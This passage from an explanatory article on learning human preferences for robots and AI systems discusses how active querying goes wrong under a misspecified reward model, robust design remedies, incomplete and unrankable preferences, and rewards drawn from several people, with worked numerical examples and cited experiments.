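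By the earlier formula for Fisher information, a balanced question about $x$ metres provides $x^2/4$ units of information about $w$. A question about ten metres therefore appears 100 times as informative as a question about one, so the learner asks only about ten. It finds that the person would accept a delay of up to 6 points for ten metres, so it infers that $w = 0.6$. After 100 answers, it estimates its error at 0.02. But the person values the one extra metre in an everyday choice at 3 points, while the robot values it at 0.6 and will wrongly refuse a 1-point delay for it.

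If the learner had asked 100 random questions about everyday choices, it would have estimated $w$ at about 3, with an error of at least 0.2. This estimate would have been less certain but much closer to the truth. More active questions would not correct the mistake, because the learner would keep asking about ten metres and the answers would keep fitting $w = 0.6$.

This follows from a general result about Bayesian learning. Let $f(x)$ be the true distribution of answers to question $x$, and $m(x,\theta)$ the distribution that the model predicts with parameters $\theta$. As answers accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on

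$$\theta_q = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the mix of questions asked and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions are from the truth. If some candidate predicts every answer correctly, it minimises this expression for any mix of questions. If no candidate does, the result depends on the mix, and an active learner picks the mix using the faulty model.

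### When random questions do better

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, known as active learning bias, in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. In their simplest simulations, the learner fitted a straight line to data from a curve, and choosing observations by information gain led to worse predictions than choosing them at random. When the learner could fit a curve, choosing by information gain improved its predictions faster.

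They then simulated people deciding whether to accept gambles, each with a possible gain and a possible loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its actual probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, active selection needed fewer questions than random selection. Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and allows for distorted probabilities and a stronger response to losses. Active selection led to systematically worse predictions for these people over 100 questions. The bias was generally larger when the model fitted the person less well.

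Overestimating the noise in the answers reduced the bias. In the straight-line simulations, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise eliminated it. The learner also chose slightly different observations when the assumed noise was higher, so Sloman and colleagues repeated the test with the original observations. The improvement was nearly the same, which means it came from the model's more cautious predictions.

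Caution does not make the estimate correct. If the robot in the earlier example assumed a $\beta$ of 0.1 instead of 1, it would estimate its error at 0.2 instead of 0.02, but its estimate of $w$ would still be 0.6. Sloman and colleagues scored predictions by the probability they gave to the actual outcomes, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so part of the improvement may come from the learner being less confident when it was wrong. They acknowledge that a more cautious learner can also conclude less from the same number of answers.

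### Simulated moral preferences

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differ in features such as years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. The learner assumes that people score each patient by a weighted sum of such features. It chooses comparisons at random, by information gain, or by how close they are to its current boundary between the two answers.

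The simulated people departed from the learner's model in three ways:

- Some used a short series of if-then rules, such as a cut-off at a certain age. With many features, information gain was slightly more accurate than random selection after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random selection or worse.
- Some let one feature change the importance of another, for instance by giving more weight to dependents when a patient was young. Active selection helped when there were far fewer such interactions than features.
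- Some considered features that the learner could not see. The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage of active selection became.

Active selection therefore helped when the model was roughly right and lost its advantage as the mismatch grew. Random errors were less of a problem. Information gain did better than random selection when people often made mistakes on close decisions, but it rarely helped when the weights varied from one answer to the next.

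In these simulations a poor model mostly removed the benefit of active selection, whereas in the gambling simulations it made active selection harmful. One reason may be that Keswani and colleagues measured how many choices the learner predicted correctly, so a confident mistake counted no more than a hesitant one. Both studies used simulated people, so they show the effect of a given mismatch but not how large the mismatch is with real people.

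### Remedies and what they cost

Some recent methods keep the model but trust it less. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change both the learning rule and the score for choosing queries. In the simplest version, the learner raises the likelihood to a power $\omega$:

$$P_\omega(r \mid D) \propto P(r)\,P(D \mid r)^{\omega}$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and a smaller $\omega$ gives each answer less weight. One of the four simulated tasks was to learn a person's preferences from ten choices between baskets of goods. With $\omega = 0.6$, the method's error was low whether or not the model was correct.

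Barlas and colleagues also tested more elaborate versions that give less weight to suspicious observations. These did well with corrupted measurements but could not be used on the basket choices, because they require a differentiable likelihood. In a drug-concentration task, the robust methods learned more slowly than standard information gain when the model was right. The researchers tested outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are different from a reward function with the wrong form. In the robot example, setting $\omega$ to 0.6 would increase the estimated error from 0.02 to 0.026 and leave $w$ at 0.6.

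*Maximin* methods optimise for the worst case instead. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses experiments as if the model were wrong in the least favourable way, and derives a more cautious form of information gain from this.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, change which questions the learner asks. Let $f^*$ be the true value of a prediction, $\bar f$ the prediction of the best model available to the learner, and $\hat f$ the prediction of the model it has learned so far. The squared error is

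$$(\hat f - f^*)^2 = (\bar f - f^*)^2 + (\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)$$

If the best model is 2 too high and the learned model is 1 higher than that, the squared error is $4 + 1 + 4 = 9$. If the learned model is 1 lower than the best model, the squared error is $4 + 1 - 4 = 1$, because the two errors partly cancel. The score multiplies information gain by two other factors. One is higher for questions that make the dataset more like the situations the learner will face. The other is higher for questions where the two errors are likely to offset each other, which the learner has to estimate with a second model.

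This score led to lower errors than random selection and standard information gain on three simulated tasks that did not involve preferences. But when Barlas and colleagues tested it on their drug task with outliers and incorrect noise assumptions, it led to much higher error than the other methods. A method that helps with one kind of wrong model may therefore fail with another.

Sloman and colleagues also suggest mixing in exploratory questions. In the robot example, simply adding them to the data would help little. If 20 of the 100 questions offered one extra metre for a 1-point delay, the estimate of $w$ would move by only about 0.005, because the model gives much more weight to the answers about ten metres.

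Those questions are much more useful as a check. With $w = 0.6$, the learner's model predicts that the person will accept the 1-point delay 40 per cent of the time, but the person accepts it 88 per cent of the time. If they accept nine out of ten such offers, the learner can detect a problem, because the probability of nine or more acceptances under its model is about 1 in 600. A check on the actively chosen questions would have found no problem, because the model predicts the answers about ten metres perfectly. The check requires ten answers that have almost no value under the model.

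Once a check fails, the learner needs a wider set of candidates. The robot could estimate a separate value for each distance, but it would then have ten unknowns instead of one and need more answers. More flexible models can fit almost any pattern, though Sloman and colleagues warn that these models' parameters are often harder to interpret.

Widening the set of reward functions is safer than widening the set of planners. If the learner allows for every possible planner, some pair of planner and reward function $R$ will always fit the person's answers, but so will another pair with the reward function $-R$. The learner then can't determine which of the two the person wants by checking its predictions.

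## When there is no single reward to find

A learner that widens its set of reward functions still assumes that one of them is the person's own. This can be false even if the person answers sincerely and never makes a mistake. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes a choice between two medical treatments. One would add about 20 years of life at 70 per cent of full quality, and the other about 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying gives 14 and 13.5 quality-adjusted years, but this calculation assumes a rate at which the patient would trade length of life for quality. If the patient has no such rate, there may be no fact about which treatment they prefer for a query to discover.

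Economists call a person's preferences incomplete if, for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Standard utility theory rules this out with an axiom called completeness. Aumann (1962) developed a version of the theory without this axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it is hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

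### Telling incomparability from indifference

Suppose a robot must take longer to stay one metre further from a bystander. Let $w$ be the longest delay, in minutes, that a person would accept for the extra metre. The person would clearly accept a delay of less than 0.3 minutes and refuse one of more than 0.6, but their values don't determine an answer for delays in between.

If the robot offers the extra metre for a delay of 0.45 minutes, the person cannot say whether they want it. They might be indifferent, or they might be unable to compare the two options. To find out which, the robot cuts the delay to 0.35 minutes, which the person clearly prefers to 0.45. If they were indifferent between the first offer and no change, they would prefer the new offer to no change. If they still cannot say, they were unable to compare the original options.

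Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) trace its history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In Joseph Raz's version, a person is choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career would still not be clearly better than the musical one, so the original two careers were not equally good.

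Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Some philosophers think the person just doesn't know which option is better. John Broome argues that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which option is better. Ruth Chang argues that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Vagueness and parity have much the same consequence for a learner, because both leave a range of weights that further questions cannot narrow. Ignorance is different, since time or information might lead the person to a single weight. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) cites Amartya Sen's names for the two situations, in which incompleteness is "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values.

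### A set of utility functions

Incomplete preferences still have a precise mathematical form. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a person who satisfies the other standard axioms ranks lotteries by a set $U$ of utility functions. A lottery here is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The person finds lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$ if and only if every function in the set agrees:

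$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

If two functions in $U$ strictly disagree about a pair, the person does not rank that pair. Completeness is the special case in which a single function is enough. Aumann (1964) corrected his own earlier theorems, one of which was false unless he strengthened the continuity axiom or assumed that a finite number of linear functions defined the ranking.

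In the robot example, an option with $m$ extra metres and a delay of $d$ minutes has the utility

$$u_w = w\,m - d, \qquad 0.3 \le w \le 0.6$$

Each utility is linear in $w$, so two options that are ranked the same way at 0.3 and 0.6 are also ranked that way at every weight in between. The person's rankings would therefore be the same if $U$ contained only 0.3 and 0.6.

A set of utility functions has the same form as a consistent set, but the two can mean different things. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) gives two reasons for using such a set. A person may be unable to rank the options, or may have complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified. If the preferences are complete, the learner should try to shrink the set to one function. If the person can't rank the options, the learner should find the set itself,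 and shrinking it further introduces an error.

### Searching for a weight that does not exist

Suppose the learner assumes that $w$ is a single number between 0 and 1 and looks for it by binary search. The person must accept or refuse each offer, and picks arbitrarily when their values do not determine the choice.

| Delay offered for one metre | Do the person's values settle it? | Forced answer | Range the learner keeps |
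|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Accept | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Yes | Refuse | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Yes | Refuse | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | No | Refuse | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| 0.53125 | No | Accept | 0.531 to 0.5625 |

After ten answers, the range is only 0.001 wide. If the person had refused the first offer, the search would have ended between 0.3 and 0.5 instead. The answers never contradict one another, because each question falls inside the remaining range, so either answer is compatible with the earlier ones.

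Repeating the search might expose the problem if the person picks at random, since the new search would probably end at a different point. But a person who refuses whenever they are unsure would lead the learner to 0.3 every time.

Now suppose the person may also answer "I can't rank these". This differs from "About Equal", which a learner would treat as evidence that the true weight is near the delay it offered. The person answers "I can't rank these" to the first offer, 0.5, so the lower end of the gap must be below 0.5 and the upper end above it. The learner then runs two searches, one for each end.

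For the lower end, it offers 0.25 (accept), 0.375 (can't rank), 0.3125 (can't rank) and 0.28125 (accept), so the lower end is between 0.281 and 0.3125. For the upper end, it offers 0.75 (refuse), 0.625 (refuse), 0.5625 (can't rank) and 0.59375 (can't rank), so the upper end is between 0.594 and 0.625. Locating both ends to within 0.008 takes thirteen questions in all, while the forced search takes seven to find its false point with the same precision.

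Once the learner has found both ends of the gap, it can stop asking questions. It can predict that the person will answer "I can't rank these" to an offer of 0.45, so that question has no information gain. The gap is still 0.3 wide, but that width is now part of the learner's model of the person.

Karni and Vierø define the same kind of interval for a gamble. It contains all the guaranteed amounts of money that a person cannot rank against the gamble, and its width measures how incomplete the person's preferences are. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, measured such intervals in the laboratory. Participants compared a gamble with each sum on a list and could say they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the sum, or not sure.

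Giving people a reason to report the interval truthfully is harder. In that experiment, participants also had to name a single best estimate, and only that estimate affected their payment. More recently, *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2024) addressed the problem for beliefs. It developed an incentive-compatible method for eliciting a range of probabilities for an event and showed in three experiments that the method is feasible.

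### Acting only when every remaining reward agrees

The difference between the two searches matters most when the robot acts on what it has learned. A cautious robot, for example, might leave its usual route only if the change is an improvement under every remaining reward function.

| Weights the learner still allows | Adds a metre if the delay is below | Gives up a metre if this saves more than |
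|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 (never) | 1 minute |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 0.54 only | 0.54 minutes | 0.54 minutes |

Correct narrowing, from the first row to the second, permits more actions, all of which the person's values support. False narrowing to 0.54 permits still more. The robot may now accept a 0.5-minute delay for an extra metre, which is a net loss of 0.2 minutes at a weight of 0.3. It may also give up a metre to save 0.55 minutes, which is a loss at a weight of 0.6. The rule protects the person only while the remaining set contains every function in $U$.

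The rule also makes the robot slow to change course. In Karni and Vierø's model of an investor, greater incompleteness makes the investor react less to price changes. The robot's behavior therefore depends heavily on its usual route, which someone has to choose.

Minimax regret, the rule that Regan and Boutilier use, would be more decisive. For a delay of 0.4 minutes, accepting could lose up to 0.1 and refusing up to 0.2, so the robot would accept. This is reasonable if one of the weights is true and the learner doesn't know which. If none of them is true, the numbers don't measure a loss that the person might suffer, and the rule needs some other justification.

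A robot allowed to choose freely between unranked options could end up with a result that is worse at every weight. It might start with the extra metre and a delay of 0.35 minutes, switch to no extra metre and no delay, then switch to the extra metre with a delay of 0.45 minutes. The person cannot rank the options in either switch, yet the robot ends up with the same distance as at the start and a longer delay. The unanimity rule forbids both switches.

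### Do forced choices reveal a real ranking?

A serious argument for ignoring all this is that people have to act, and their choices may be the best evidence of what they prefer. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), the psychologist Duncan Luce explicitly studied preferences in terms of choice rather than judgement. On this view, someone who says "I can't rank these" may just be avoiding the effort of deciding.

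Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) ran the best test of the view so far in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. They asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Each person made the comparisons twice, in random order. In one round they had to pick a gamble, and in the other they could also say that they ranked the two exactly the same or did not know. An algorithm used the answers from the round with more options to choose a gamble for that person. It ignored every "don't know", so people had a reason to withhold answers that might mislead it.

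In the freer round, 39 per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in about 3 per cent of comparisons. They seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93 per cent called the two equal and less than 1 per cent said they did not know. They tended to report indifference between similar gambles and "don't know" between very different ones. Knowing the exact probability of winning made little difference, which suggests that most of the incompleteness came from people's attitudes to risk.

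Forcing people to choose made their answers less coherent. When participants had to choose, they violated transitivity in 4.0 per cent of cases, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the freer round, they did so in 1.7 per cent of cases counting only strict preferences, or 3.3 per cent including violations that involved ties. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a similar effect with headsets. People who could pay 50 pence or £1 to postpone a decision generally made more consistent choices than people who had to decide at once.

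Nielsen and Rigotti nevertheless conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments, because "don't know" was so rare. That conclusion does not extend to an active learner, because they used a fixed list of comparisons, whereas a binary search moves towards the questions that are hardest to answer. In the robot example, three of the first five questions fall in the gap, and so does every later one. Complexity also increased the share of people who said "don't know" at least once, which rose to 76 per cent when Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs and replaced others with convoluted formulas.

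People also do not always notice that they lack a preference. Participants who stated a strict preference in the freer round picked the other gamble 14 per cent of the time when forced to choose. These reversals were most common on the questions where other people said "don't know", with correlations of at least 0.8. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reflect hidden incompleteness, but people would also make more ordinary mistakes on hard questions.

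Other experiments disagree about how much incompleteness explains:

- Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, had people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Many choices fitted standard expected utility, but those that didn't were often incompatible even with a very general class of complete preferences. Everyone prefers more money, so this incompleteness came from beliefs and not from tastes.
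- *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half of its participants behaved as one model of incomplete preferences predicts.
- Bouacida found that allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain any more of the observed choices, and that indifference was widespread.
- Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, found that random variation in choice was consistent with 75 to 80 per cent of the cases in which people chose a mixture of two lotteries.

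A set of utility functions may also be the wrong model of a person's preferences. It allows people to leave pairs of options unranked, but it rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data with both unranked pairs and cycles, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model that allows for both in the standard framework for choice under uncertainty.

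On balance, the experiments support offering a "can't rank" answer. People rarely choose it when they do have a ranking, so offering it does little harm, and when they don't have one, it keeps the search from producing a spurious weight. A learner can still present a forced choice afterwards, as long as it uses the answer only to predict behaviour and not to shrink the set.

### Preferences that form while the learner asks

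An answer may also create the preference it seems to report. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes an experiment in which 48 per cent of people chose one option over another. A second group did a matching task, stating what value would make the two options equally good, and their answers favoured that same option only 12 per cent of the time. Describing the same alternatives differently can also change preferences in predictable ways. If each method gives a different ranking, it is unclear which ranking the learner should treat as the person's reward.

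In the robot example, the wording of a question can affect the weight the learner finds. Suppose the person refuses any change they are unsure about. The learner will find a weight of 0.3 if it asks what delay they would accept for an extra metre, and 0.6 if it asks how much time they would have to save before giving up a metre. Each search looks precise on its own, but together they reveal the gap. Asking both ways is therefore a useful check when people must choose, although someone with complete preferences who especially dislikes losing what they already have could produce the same discrepancy.

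The order of the questions can matter for a different reason. If the person accepts the arbitrary first offer of 0.5 and then tries to be consistent, they will come to treat the extra metre as worth at least 0.5. If they had refused, they might have settled on a lower weight. Information gain is the same whether the question uncovered a preference or produced one, because uncertainty falls in both cases.

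Some evidence suggests that people work out their preferences as they go. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found signs that people who had to choose became more consistent during the session, without receiving any new information. Cubitt and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic change with experience in the imprecision they measured. Growing consistency does not show whether people discovered a preference or invented one.

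An active learner's earlier questions can also be wasted if the person's preferences change, because it chose them to fit the old preferences. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who simplified their moral preferences after several comparisons, made them more complex, or replaced them entirely. The active learner recovered quickly and overtook random questioning when there were few features, but when there were many and the change was drastic, it did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse.

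### Several people behind the answers

Answers can also fail to fit one reward because they come from several people, or from one person with different purposes. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting away a banana when the fruit shelf is full. Some people would choose the shelf for cooked meals and others the shelf for toys. Separating the answers by person would not always help, since a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

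If the learner doesn't know who gave which answer, comparisons of two options may not separate groups with different preferences. Suppose half the people rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison then splits evenly. The comparisons would also split evenly if half ranked the options B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Asking people to rank all three options would distinguish the two populations immediately.

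Myers and colleagues therefore ask for rankings of $K$ options. They assume that a person picks the best option with Boltzmann probabilities, then the best of those left, and so on. If a share $\alpha_m$ of the answers comes from people with reward $R_m$, the probability of the ranking $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K$ is

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K) = \sum_{m} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(\xi_j)}}$$

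With unlimited rankings of $K$ options, the learner can recover the shares and the rewards, barring special coincidences, if there are at most $\lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups. Each reward is recovered only up to an added constant. Rankings of six options are therefore enough for two groups, and rankings of eight options are enough for six groups. To ask fewer questions, the learner chooses each set of options by its information gain about the shares and the rewards together.

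Knowing everyone's reward does not determine what the robot should do. If one person's weight is 0.3 and another's is 0.6, each of them can rank every pair of options. But a robot that acts only when both agree will behave exactly as it would for the single undecided person. Danan and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, a group that respects unanimous preferences ranks options by one or more weighted sums of its members' utilities. If the group does not settle how much weight each member gets, its preferences can be incomplete even though every member's are complete.

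The learner may also choose whom to ask. In the methods that Liu and colleagues review, each annotator $j$ has a reliability $\beta_j$, and the learner picks the question and the annotator together:

$$(x^*, j^*) = \arg\max_{x,\,j}\; A(x, j)$$

where $A$ is an acquisition function such as information gain. For an evenly balanced comparison, Fisher information is proportional to $\beta_j^2$, so an annotator with $\beta = 2$ provides four times as much as one with $\beta = 1$. Many of these methods assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every topic, though a newer one lets reliability vary with the type of conversation.

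This works well if the annotators share one reward and differ only in how carefully they answer. If their values differ, the learner can mistake disagreement for carelessness. Suppose most annotators have a weight of 0.3 and a few have 0.6. A learner that assumes a common weight will settle near 0.3, and the few who keep accepting delays of 0.4 or 0.5 minutes will appear unreliable. It will then ask them less often, so their values will influence the estimate even less. Liu and colleagues point out that someone must first decide whether the target is an average reward, a separate reward for each person or group, or a compromise that is robust to their differences.
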